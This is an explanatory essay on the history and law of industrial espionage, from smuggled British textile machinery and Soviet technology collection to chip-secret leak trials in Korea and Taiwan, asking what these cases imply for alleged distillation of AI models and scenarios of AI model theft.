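# Industrial Espionage in Technology Competition and What It Implies for AI

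## What technology theft is and how it became a question about AI

Industrial espionage is the taking of a rival's technical or business secrets by covert or unlawful means. Companies do it to one another, and governments do it to benefit their own industries. In 1810 and 1811 Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in Britain, which then banned the export of textile machinery. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts Lowell among the Yankees who did some of the most effective spying in the early British mills. By September 2026 the United States was the country complaining. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), American intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese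 companies of sending millions of requests to American AI models and training their own models on the answers. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless.

Countries have long taken technology from one another. Whether anyone should be surprised or especially worried when the technology is AI depends partly on what counts as taking, and people use the word "theft" for many things that no court would punish.

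Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret can be almost any kind of information, such as a formula, a prototype, a manufacturing process or a piece of software. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and its value must come from the fact that competitors neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. A firm that leaves its process on an open server may therefore no longer have a trade secret. An inventor who patents a machine publishes how it works in return for a temporary monopoly, so someone who copies it infringes a right but does not spy.

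Economic espionage is industrial espionage that a government runs or sponsors. American law defines it slightly differently. The United States Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) applies to anyone who takes a trade secret intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an organisation that it substantially owns or controls. An engineer acting alone can therefore commit the crime, even if no official ordered it. Jurors have convicted one former Google engineer over the company's AI secrets. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. A company can be fined up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided by stealing. Counting those costs is sensible, because a thief is after the results of the years and money that the owner spent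 finding out what works and what does not.

### Lawful and unlawful ways of catching up

Most catching up in technology involves no crime. A firm that is behind can hire people from the firm ahead, license its technology, buy its products and take them apart, read its engineers' publications, or develop the technology independently. This is true even of China, the country Western governments most often accuse of technology theft. The Cipher Brief's *The Long Arm of China's Security Services*, a hostile account of Chinese ambitions, concedes that China acquires foreign technology mainly through lawful practices, which rest on kinds of contracts long familiar in world trade. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), an American think tank's report that accuses Beijing of running an elaborate espionage system, also calls the movement of talent between countries legitimate and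 even beneficial.

Whether acquiring or using a trade secret is lawful depends mostly on the means. In the United States Code, "improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. The Code expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) makes nearly the same distinction. It allows anyone to discover a secret independently, or to observe, study, disassemble and test a product that is on public sale, but it prohibits copying documents or files without authority and using a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. A company that buys a secret also breaks the law if it ought to have known that the seller was using it unlawfully.

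Hiring and licensing can each be a legitimate way to transfer technology or a means of stealing it, depending on what is transferred and how it is used. An engineer who changes jobs may bring the new employer years of skill and a good sense of which approaches fail. If the engineer also brings the old employer's design files, they are what security officers call an insider, a person with authorised access who takes secrets or passes them on. Similarly, a licensee is no longer a legitimate customer if they use the drawings for a product that the contract excludes. In practice, it is hard to separate general skill from a particular secret because an engineer carries both in their head.

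The European directive also has catch-all clauses that make a practice lawful if it fits "honest commercial practices" and unlawful if it goes against them. The legal boundary therefore depends partly on what people in business consider decent, and opinion on that has changed a great deal.

Britain is the clearest example, because for about a century it made the hiring itself a crime. An Act of 1719 (Jeremy dates it to 1718) punished anyone who enticed a worker in wool, metal or clockmaking to leave for a foreign country, with a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence. Offering a clothworker better wages abroad was enough to break the law, even if no one stole a document or breached a contract. An Act of 1749 raised the penalty to £500 and twelve months for each worker enticed, and £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. Workers who practised their trade abroad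 and ignored a British envoy's warning to come home within six months lost the right to inherit or hold land in the kingdom and became aliens in law. In October 1811 the government was still publicising these penalties, printing a summary in The Gazette, its official newspaper, on the ground that artisans kept leaving.

British artisans could lose their inheritance for going abroad, but other governments recruited or rewarded them. Routledge's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between Britain and France, describes how France kept recruiting key British workers and acquiring British machines throughout the century despite the ban. Pennsylvania's legislature voted £100 to John Hague in 1788 as part of its support for new manufactures, and by Jeremy's account, Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire for America after reading about that premium in a newspaper.

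In May 1824 a House of Commons committee under Joseph Hume recommended the entire repeal of Britain's laws against the emigration of artisans. Its resolutions, published in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, called the laws "both unjust and impolitic". The committee found that many able workers had gone abroad regardless, and it thought that no law, old or new, could stop those determined to leave. Workers also resented being kept from the best market for their labour while richer people took their capital wherever they liked. Parliament repealed many of the provisions within two years. The committee was less sure about machines and wanted more evidence. Britain continued to control their export until 1843, so for nearly twenty years skilled workers could lawfully emigrate while it was still illegal to export some of the machines they knew how to run.

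Recruiters can now openly triple an engineer's salary to hire them, a practice Parliament once punished with prison. This matters when counting thefts across the centuries, because many acts that eighteenth-century Britain treated as crimes would not count as theft under the rules of 2026. Some acts that governments now tolerate may later be treated as crimes.

### The disputed border in AI

AI developers' secrets include model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a working AI model. Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how that improve AI models or make them cheaper to train. Someone who breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights, or takes documents that describe the insights, clearly commits industrial espionage under both American and European rules.

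Distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call it a legitimate and useful research technique, but they object to the scale, target and method of its use by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. For the main companies, they list which versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each one drew on and for which skills. The agencies say the companies got round the American developers' geographic restrictions and broke their terms of use by reaching the models partly through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

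China disputes both the facts and the label. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited the country's AI to its own "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, the commerce ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard.

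An American developer has a respectable legal argument. If the distillers hid who they were to get access, that looks like misrepresentation, which American law lists as an improper means. International trade law also offers some support. Article 39 of the *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, in the text provided by Taiwan's intellectual property office, obliges members to protect undisclosed information from people who acquire it by dishonest commercial practices. A note to the article includes breach of contract among these practices.

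The distiller can argue, however, that a chatbot's replies are what the developer sells, and that American law permits reverse engineering a product on sale. European law permits it too, unless the buyer has accepted a valid duty not to do it, which terms of use may impose. A reply given to any paying customer also may not be a secret at all. The case for secrecy looks stronger for the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which some developers conceal. The agencies allege that the companies sought this reasoning.

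Even if the developer wins this argument, the conduct is industrial espionage by companies. The agencies' wording does not amount to a charge of economic espionage, because government awareness falls short of government sponsorship. Journalists have been less careful. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026) presented the advisory as an allegation that Chinese firms stole trade secrets, though that phrase does not appear in the agencies' executive summary. If every distillation campaign counts as theft, AI theft is already routine, but a narrower definition leaves far fewer cases.

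### From attempt to harm

A thief who obtains a secret still has to use it to benefit. In *From Exploitation to Innovation*, Lindsay and Cheung (2015) studied Chinese hacking of foreign companies and divided the path from espionage to success into three stages: illicit acquisition, absorption by the thief's own institutions, and application against competitors. Value can be lost at each stage, and they were sceptical that the hacking, though impressive, brought China a meaningful strategic advantage. Adding the attempt before these stages and the consequences for other people after them gives five steps.

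- **Attempt.** Someone sets out to take a secret.
- **Acquisition.** The secret reaches the thief. Many attempts end before this point because the defences hold or the insider loses heart.
- **Absorption.** The thief turns the acquired technology into something that works in the thief's own factories or laboratories. In Philadelphia Joseph Hague, who had built the first spinning jenny known there, failed to assemble a more advanced English machine, a spinning mule, that arrived in 1783. The Americans had the machine and still could not spin with it.
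- **Advantage.** The working technology brings the thief closer to the leader, or past it. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated that without its spies East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.
- **Harm.** Somebody else ends up worse off. It may be the owner, who loses sales, or the owner's country, which loses its lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead. If the technology is dangerous it may be people who had no part in the contest.

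Technology theft can give the thief an advantage without harming the public. If a stolen loom makes cloth cheaper, the thief profits and the first owner loses some customers, but people who buy cloth are better off.

The probabilities of the steps also multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival state is certain to try, and that each of the four later steps has an even chance of succeeding if the one before it does. The attempt then leads to harm one time in sixteen, or one in eight if better hacking makes acquisition certain too. A determined thief who fails can also try again, which raises the odds of acquisition over time. Still, the example shows why two people can agree that espionage is everywhere and disagree widely about how much damage to expect from it.

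### The question

Writers on AI risk increasingly rely on theft scenarios, which are forecasts or risk analyses in which someone steals AI technology and this changes the course of events. In *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, China steals the weights of a leading American model. Readers can draw on history to respond to these scenarios in two opposite ways.

One view is that technology theft is a routine business cost. Britain lost its looms and many of its spinners to foreigners and remained a rich country, and companies in every advanced industry have lived with spies for generations. On this view, a developer should budget for theft roughly as a shop budgets for shoplifting, and forecasters are wrong to treat a single theft as a catastrophic turning point.

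The other response to the same record is to worry more. If capable states try to steal whatever technology matters most to them, and they now think AI matters most, somebody will certainly try to steal it. A company or government whose plans depend on keeping its AI secrets for several years would then be relying on something that has seldom happened.

If every major power steals technology, is AI theft an ordinary business risk that deserves less alarm, or a near certainty that deserves more? The premise may be false, or true only of some kinds of theft. The right level of alarm depends on both how likely a theft is to succeed and how serious the consequences would be. "Ordinary" can mean frequent or mild, and although colds and car crashes are both frequent, only colds are usually mild. Less alarm is justified only if AI theft is mild as well as frequent, and more alarm only if attempts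 succeed and the thief can use what it steals.

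## How skilled workers and insiders carry technology away

The oldest way to acquire a rival's technology is to recruit someone who understands it. A manufacturer or government that has fallen behind offers a person in the leading workshop money, a better position or a share of the business. The recruit brings the knowledge in their head, in a notebook, or as a machine in a crate. The buyer then tries to build a working copy, preferably with the recruit there to point out what is wrong with it. A visitor who looks carefully and asks good questions can sometimes learn enough to copy the technology without any employee changing sides.

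### What the carriers brought and what people built from it

François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit missionary, was one such visitor. Europeans paid high prices for hard white Chinese porcelain, and nearly everyone who had tried to imitate it had failed. In *The First Letter from Père d'Entrecolles*, dated 1 September 1712, he told a fellow Jesuit that he had learned how potters made porcelain while visiting his converts in Jingdezhen, the centre of the industry. He thought a detailed description "should be of some use in Europe". His second letter, from 1722, included specific ingredients and proportions. He wrote that a mineral called hoa-che could replace kaolin, the white clay that gives porcelain its solidity, but he had heard that the porcelain would collapse if the potter added more than two parts of another ingredient, petuntse, to eight of hoa-che.

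This is a borderline case of espionage, since he had a genuine reason to be in the town and his letters were soon published. The French were also slow to benefit. He seems to have mixed up the names of the two main ingredients, and the royal factory at Sèvres didn't make hard-paste porcelain until around 1770, after the French had found kaolin near Limoges. By then the Germans at Meissen had been making it for sixty years, having worked out the secret independently before his first letter reached Europe.

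John Holker, a Manchester textile manufacturer, fled to France after fighting for the Stuarts in the rising of 1745. French officials sent him back to England in secret to recruit artisans, and he set up a cotton works at Rouen with those who followed him. The crown made him an inspector general of manufactures in 1755. The historian Stephen Mihm, in Gulf News' *China didn't invent industrial espionage*, describes a campaign that ranged from stealing plans to organised recruitment of British artisans. In 1771 Holker's son brought back detailed drawings of the spinning jenny, a machine that let one worker spin many threads at once.

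Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 without any drawings. He had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill owned by a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose spinning frames ran on water power. According to Mihm, he boarded the ship disguised as a farmer. In Pawtucket, Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought some machines of Arkwright's type, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and by the end of 1790 the mill was spinning cotton by water power. Brown had lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and that documents do not capture.

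In *While America Sleeps*, the journalist Fialka describes how Francis Cabot Lowell, who wanted the power loom, settled his family in Edinburgh, gave his health as the reason, and made long trips to the mill districts of Lancashire and Derbyshire. Mills were supposed to keep foreigners out, but some owners made exceptions. Edward Temple Booth, who owned a worsted mill in Norwich, reasoned that he could show visitors complicated machinery because seeing it made copying look harder. Customs officers searched the Lowells' baggage twice as they left and found nothing unusual.

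Fialka concludes that Lowell probably carried the design in his head, while Mihm has him secretly making detailed drawings. There is little evidence for either version, because Lowell kept no diary and seems to have told nobody how he did it. It is more certain that he and Paul Moody, a skilled mechanic, built a working loom. His company then opened a mill at Waltham, Massachusetts, that handled every step from raw cotton to finished cloth, which was still unusual in Britain. In 1816 he went to Washington and persuaded Congress to impose a tariff of 6.25 cents per square yard on imported cotton cloth, which protected his mill from British competition.

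### What the American government did

Lowell was a private businessman, but officials had been helping people like him since before the federal government existed. In 1787 Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant who later became Alexander Hamilton's assistant at the Treasury, sent an agent to England to collect models of textile machines. British customs officers seized the agent's trunk. Coxe then partnered with George Parkinson, an English weaver who knew a flax-spinning machine that two men in Darlington had invented. Parkinson patented his version in the United States in 1791, and a manufacturing society that Hamilton promoted hired him.

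Hamilton made the policy explicit that December in his *Report on Manufactures*, which Coxe helped to draft. The report proposed rewarding people who brought "improvements and secrets of extraordinary value" into the country. It also observed that manufacturing nations usually banned the export of their best machines under severe penalties, and suggested that the United States do the same. Like the British, Hamilton wanted technology to flow in but not out.

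Congress never adopted his whole programme, and states and private societies paid most of the bounties. Pennsylvania voted John Hague £100, for example, and Mihm writes that a range of public authorities and associations offered money for workers who could build and run British machines. They had learned that the machines were of limited use without people to run and repair them. Some smuggled machines did get through, but one British official in America intercepted four textile machines hidden in crates and casks meant for crockery.

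American patent law also made it easier to copy British inventions. The first federal patent act, of 1790, did not distinguish between Americans and foreigners, but its replacement in 1793 allowed only citizens to apply. A British inventor therefore could not get an American patent, and an American could copy the invention without infringing one. In 1800 Congress extended eligibility to foreigners who had lived in the country for two years, and in 1836 to other foreigners. Even then, an application cost a British subject $500 and an American $30.

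The early patent acts required an invention to be new, which should have stopped Americans from patenting machines they had imported, but the historian Doron Ben-Atar argues in *Trade Secrets* (2004) that the requirement had little effect. From 1793 to 1836 officials registered patents without checking whether the claims were true, and much of the political elite had some connection with the smuggling of technology. In Ben-Atar's view, the young republic had strict principles about intellectual property but seldom applied them to European inventions. Parkinson's patent fits this account well, because he and Coxe made little secret of where the machine came from.

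### Britain's bans and how well they worked

Britain's laws against enticing artisans abroad, in force from 1719 to 1824, punished the recruiter, and the emigrant could lose his property. Parliament also banned the export of stocking frames in 1696 and extended the ban to cotton and linen machinery in 1774. The textile ban, as Mihm quotes it, covered "any machine, engine, tool, press, paper, utensil or implement whatsoever". By the 1780s an exporter could forfeit the goods, be fined £200 and spend a year in prison. Making or exporting drawings of mill machinery was also a crime, according to Fialka, and mill owners added precautions such as oaths of secrecy and high walls topped with spikes and broken glass. From 1825 the government could license exceptions to the machinery ban, which ended in 1843.

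Historians broadly agree that the bans slowed the flow of technology but did not stop it. J. R. Harris's history of the Anglo-French rivalry describes the French recruiting despite the bans, and Jeremy's case of a spinning mule that nobody in Philadelphia could assemble shows the delay.

Arkwright opened his first water-powered spinning mill in 1771, and Slater had one running nineteen years later, in 1790. The delay looks longer for the power loom, partly because the machine worked badly for years after Edmund Cartwright patented his first version in 1785. Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and Lowell's company was weaving by about 1814, so Lowell took the technology at roughly the time it became useful.

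The law also doesn't explain all of either gap. Before 1807 Americans could buy good British cloth cheaply, so few had much reason to make their own. The trade embargo and then the War of 1812 changed that. The bans were probably most effective when they separated a machine from the people who understood it, as happened in Philadelphia, and least effective against someone like Slater, who could rebuild the machine himself. If so, Parliament had its priorities backwards after 1824, when it let artisans emigrate but continued to restrict machine exports.

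### The same route between companies

Employers today protect their technology with contracts, computer logs and trade secret law rather than the walls and oaths British mill owners used. The way rivals approach people who know the technology has changed much less. One well-known American case began with the purchase of a whole company.

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, which became the company Waymo. He worked on lidar, the laser sensors that the cars use to map their surroundings. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 confidential files, and the next month he resigned and started a self-driving truck company, Otto. Uber bought Otto in August 2016 for a reported $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving research. Waymo grew suspicious when a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled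 one of Waymo's, and it sued Uber in February 2017.

Uber replied that the files had never reached its systems and that its engineers had designed their own lidar. The companies settled in February 2018 after four days of testimony, so no jury decided whether Uber's sensors used Waymo's secrets. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use its confidential information, but did not admit having used any. Prosecutors later charged Levandowski with 33 counts of trade secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. Hiring Levandowski had cost Uber a great deal, but by then it had sold its self-driving division and had no self-driving car of its own.

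South Korean prosecutors say that former Samsung employees gave the company's process for making 18-nanometre DRAM to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016. DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones, and Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, about $1.1 billion, developing the process. The central document in the prosecutions is the Process Recipe Plan, which sets out roughly 600 manufacturing steps with the equipment and settings for each.

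Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports the prosecution's claim that CXMT had a plan called Project Hefei. Under the alleged plan, CXMT would obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and be making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. The recruitment is easier to establish. The Korean journalist Chae (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"* ("100% Samsung's"), reports that CXMT offered Samsung engineers at least twice their salary after tax, and that some joined through a fertiliser company it had set up. CXMT executives referred to Samsung by the code name Yellow Mountain.

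The researcher who allegedly took the recipe used a method similar to Lowell's. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* explains that he believed Samsung would notice if he copied or photographed the files, so he wrote the steps out by hand in a company-issued notebook. Investigators say the recipe filled twelve pages. They discovered the scheme only in 2022, when they searched a server while looking into a different leak and found photographs of the recipe in a presentation file. He is now a fugitive in China, and Interpol has a notice out for his arrest.

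The courts have since revised the sentences. A former Samsung manager named Kim, CXMT's first head of development, received seven years in February 2025 and six on appeal that July. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced him to six years and four months (Asia Today, *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*). Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung and planned equipment purchases for CXMT, also received seven years at first, but the appeal court cut this to five in October 2026. The judges reduced his sentence because he had not worked directly on development and was helping to establish the facts as a witness in related cases (Lee, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*).

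Much of what the public knows about how CXMT used the recipe comes from Jeon's cooperation. He testified that he was completely certain the recipe was Samsung's, because CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once in 2018 and no company would risk that much on an unproven process. The inference is reasonable, but he made it while seeking a shorter sentence, after denying everything at his first trial. Most of the other defendants say that they did not know of any stolen recipe and that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience. CXMT said in 2019 that its technology began with documents it acquired from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker.

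CXMT took years to turn the recipe into a product, wherever it came from. According to Chae, the company began mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM only in 2023, long after the date in the alleged plan. It was still the first company in China to do so and the fourth in the world. Prosecutors estimate that Samsung lost 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, but that figure depends on how many of CXMT's customers would otherwise have bought from Samsung.

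Other Korean cases are smaller and have more ordinary motives. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that an SK Hynix employee in China leaked secrets about image sensors while seeking work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. He had printed or photographed documents from SK Hynix's server. *승진 탈락하자 반도체 핵심기술 중국에 넘긴 연구원 항소심서 ‘실형’* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) describes a researcher who gave a Chinese firm a technology for polishing silicon wafers after his employer passed him over for promotion. The appeal court upheld his prison term and lengthened his accomplices' terms.

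In Taiwan, secrets from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, went to one of its suppliers, the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, which sells TSMC the machines that etch patterns into chips. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he repeatedly asked former colleagues from 2023 to 2025 for confidential details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. They said Tokyo Electron could use the material, which had been photographed, to test and improve its machines and so win more orders from TSMC.

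TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025. In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, less than the 14 prosecutors had asked for. Three TSMC employees received six, three and two years, and a Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence received a suspended sentence. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but suspended the fine on condition that the unit pay the same amount to TSMC and the treasury. This was the first case against a company under the part of Taiwan's National Security Act that protects core technologies. Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee and said it had found no evidence that the information had reached third parties.

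South Korea has been slower to treat such leaks as a matter of national security. Its espionage law covered only spying for enemy states until 13 September 2026, when it began to cover spying for any foreign country. However, Park (2026) points out in *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로* that the law protects "state secrets" and mentions neither core industrial technologies nor foreign companies. A bill before the National Assembly would add both and raise the minimum sentence from three years to ten.

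### Skill or secret?

Courts usually start from the rule that employees may take their general skill to a new job, including skill that the old employer paid for, but not the old employer's secrets. This rule is hard to apply because many secrets are experience that someone has written down. For example, an engineer who has spent years on a production line knows that a certain step fails if the gas flows too fast. That knowledge is part of the engineer's skill, but it may also be part of the employer's secret recipe.

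Whether a departing employee took a document is a poor test of whether he took a trade secret. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a client list could be a trade secret even if former employees carried it away in their memories. Under that rule, relying on memory instead of blueprints would not have protected Slater. But in *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a chemist working for a competitor to use formulas he had developed for his former employer. It saw the formulas as part of his own skill and was reluctant to make him restart his career without it.

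Judges therefore look for something that skill cannot explain, such as a mass download shortly before a resignation. In the CXMT cases, prosecutors have the photographs and the account of the notebook. They also point out that CXMT's own recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after it hired a Korean specialist in ion implantation, the process that adds impurities to silicon. That is weaker evidence, since a good specialist would improve a recipe anyway. At his first trial, Jeon said that former Samsung engineers could reproduce the plan from memory, but on appeal, Lee reports, he said he thought this was impossible. If he was right the second time, the defence that the engineers pooled their experience fails. It is plausible that nobody can remember 600 steps with all their settings. But a team of experienced engineers might remember enough to work out much of the rest, and it is hard to say at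 what point that becomes theft.

Judges also worry about fairness to the employee. The court that first convicted Jeon gave him some credit because Samsung might not have paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets. British artisans had a similar grievance against the emigration laws.

Employers can avoid the problem by asking a court to delay an employee's move to a competitor. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), an American appeals court upheld an order that kept a manager from taking a job at Quaker for several months, reasoning that he could hardly avoid using what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject this reasoning, and the state voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. Most of the large American AI developers have their headquarters there, so their engineers can usually move directly to a rival. South Korean courts are more willing to intervene. Wang's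 *South Korean court bars former Samsung NAND designers* reports that in July 2026 a court barred two designers of flash memory chips from working for SK Hynix until 30 April 2027. The order covers only two people and one rival for less than a year, and Samsung presumably hopes that what the designers remember will be out of date when it ends.

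## How governments organise the collection of foreign technology

Unlike Samuel Slater and the Samsung engineers, an intelligence officer usually doesn't understand the technology he collects. He may have a source inside an aerospace company but not know which of its documents would help a radar designer at home, and the designer doesn't know what the officer could get. A government that wants to collect technology year after year has to connect the two. The best-documented system for doing this was the Soviet Union's, mainly because a Soviet officer gave the files to France.

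### The Soviet shopping list

The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK from its Russian initials, ran the Soviet system for collecting foreign technology. It brought together the heads of the ministries that made Soviet weapons. The Director of Central Intelligence, who led the American intelligence agencies, described how the system worked in a secret 1984 estimate, *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union*.

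The cycle started with Soviet agencies collecting foreign scientific and industrial literature in bulk. Engineers at the defence research institutes and design bureaus searched it for advances relevant to their work, and when they found something they lacked, they requested it. A technical centre compiled and ranked the requests, and the VPK made the final decision. The list it sent to the collectors gave each item's priority, budget and likely sources, the ministry that wanted it, and how long the request would stay valid. The technical centre evaluated what the collectors obtained and passed it on to the ministries. Each institute had to report monthly on what it had gained from foreign technology, and the centre turned these reports into an annual review for the VPK.

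The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper often attributed to the CIA, gives examples of the requests. In the mid-1970s the radio industry ministry wanted documents from 1974 or later on IBM's 370 mainframes, and the VPK gave the job to the KGB. Soviet engineers modelled their Ryad computers on the 370. The VPK set aside more than 50,000 rubles for documents on the American space shuttle's control system, and more than 1.25 million rubles (about $3.5 million) for a torpedo.

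The KGB collected technology through its Directorate T, which had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad in units called Line X, typically posing as science attachés or trade officials. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad and expected all of them to collect technology. For several ministries, including the one that built strategic missiles, the GRU probably filled at least twice as many requests as the KGB. The white paper attributes this partly to the GRU's bolder style.

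East European services worked from the same list. Western companies tended to find Poles or Czechoslovaks less threatening than Russians, and East European officers could travel more freely than Soviet ones in some countries, including the United States. From 1978 to 1981 William Bell, a radar specialist at the American company Hughes Aircraft, supplied Polish intelligence with material that reached Moscow. The US Department of Defense estimated that this material advanced Soviet technology by about five years.

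Much of the collecting was legal. The Soviets treated acquiring anything on the VPK's list as an intelligence operation, even if a trade official bought it openly or a scientist picked it up at a conference. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents they acquired each year were unclassified. The Director of Central Intelligence said that open publications, especially NASA's, were their largest and most important source on space technology. In June 1982 NASA released data on how the shuttle's surface heated up in flight, and it later estimated that the data could save the Soviets the equivalent of $750 million in research and development.

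Line X also made good use of invitations to American companies. Gus Weiss, an economic official on the US National Security Council staff, recalls two examples in *The Farewell Dossier*. A Soviet guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another delegation obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to see nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm as well. The request was legal, and it came too late for the Defense Department to object.

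A separate programme bought machinery for Soviet factories. The VPK mostly wanted single items to study and copy, but production lines needed equipment in quantity. Western export controls covered much of this equipment, so the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought it through dummy companies and Western brokers. American analysts identified about 300 companies in this trade, operating from 30 countries.

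### How many requests the collectors met

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year. Its collectors met about a third of them each year, at least in part, and kept pursuing the rest. From 1976 to 1980 they met more than 3,500 in full. The Soviets considered only 5 to 10 percent of these to be of the greatest importance to military research. Soviet and East European intelligence services supplied about 90 percent of that group, compared with about 60 to 70 percent of all the material collected.

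Weiss gives a much higher success rate, saying Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. He may have been counting requests over several years, or only those assigned to the KGB, whereas the white paper's figure of one-third is annual and covers all collectors. By either estimate, the Soviets got a substantial part of what was on their long lists.

Soviet military research projects used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents that the Soviet Union collected. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved about five years in developing a new radar and $55 million in research costs. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) recorded savings of at least 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980.

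However, the Soviet Union also kept about half a billion rubles a year for buying foreign hardware and documents, or 2.5 billion over the same five years. Comparing this fund with the savings is not quite fair, because the Soviets may not have spent all of it, and the savings exclude capital costs and anything their designers could not have produced at all. The white paper described the savings figures as conservative, although it acknowledged that Soviet managers liked to inflate them. It was also meant to persuade Western governments to guard their technology better, and large figures suited that purpose.

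### The Farewell papers

Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer in Directorate T who evaluated the material that Line X sent home. He had served in Paris, where a Frenchman connected with the DST, France's counter-espionage service, once helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials (Oleson, *Farewell Dossier*, 2024). In 1981 Vetrov began supplying the DST with KGB documents, about 4,000 in all. The French code-named him Farewell.

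President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. The papers named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB posts and contained over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. They also included the requests that the collectors had not yet met, so the Americans could see what the Soviets would try to steal next.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the head of the CIA, that the agency supply these items itself, altered to look genuine but fail later. He thought the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. By his account, faulty computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

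The West also used the names. Casey sent his deputy to brief the NATO governments, and about 200 Soviet officers and their sources were soon expelled or exposed. Weiss says Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. Investigators discovered Vetrov's spying after he killed a KGB colleague in a Moscow park, and the Soviet authorities executed him before much of this happened.

The best-known part of the story, a reported pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982, is also the most doubtful. In his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004), Thomas Reed, a former National Security Council staff member, wrote that the CIA had doctored pipeline software before the KGB stole it from a Canadian supplier. The software supposedly raised the pressure until the pipeline blew up, in the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*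 (2013) repeats the account but notes that the archive had found no government documents to support it. Weiss mentions turbines on a pipeline but no explosion.

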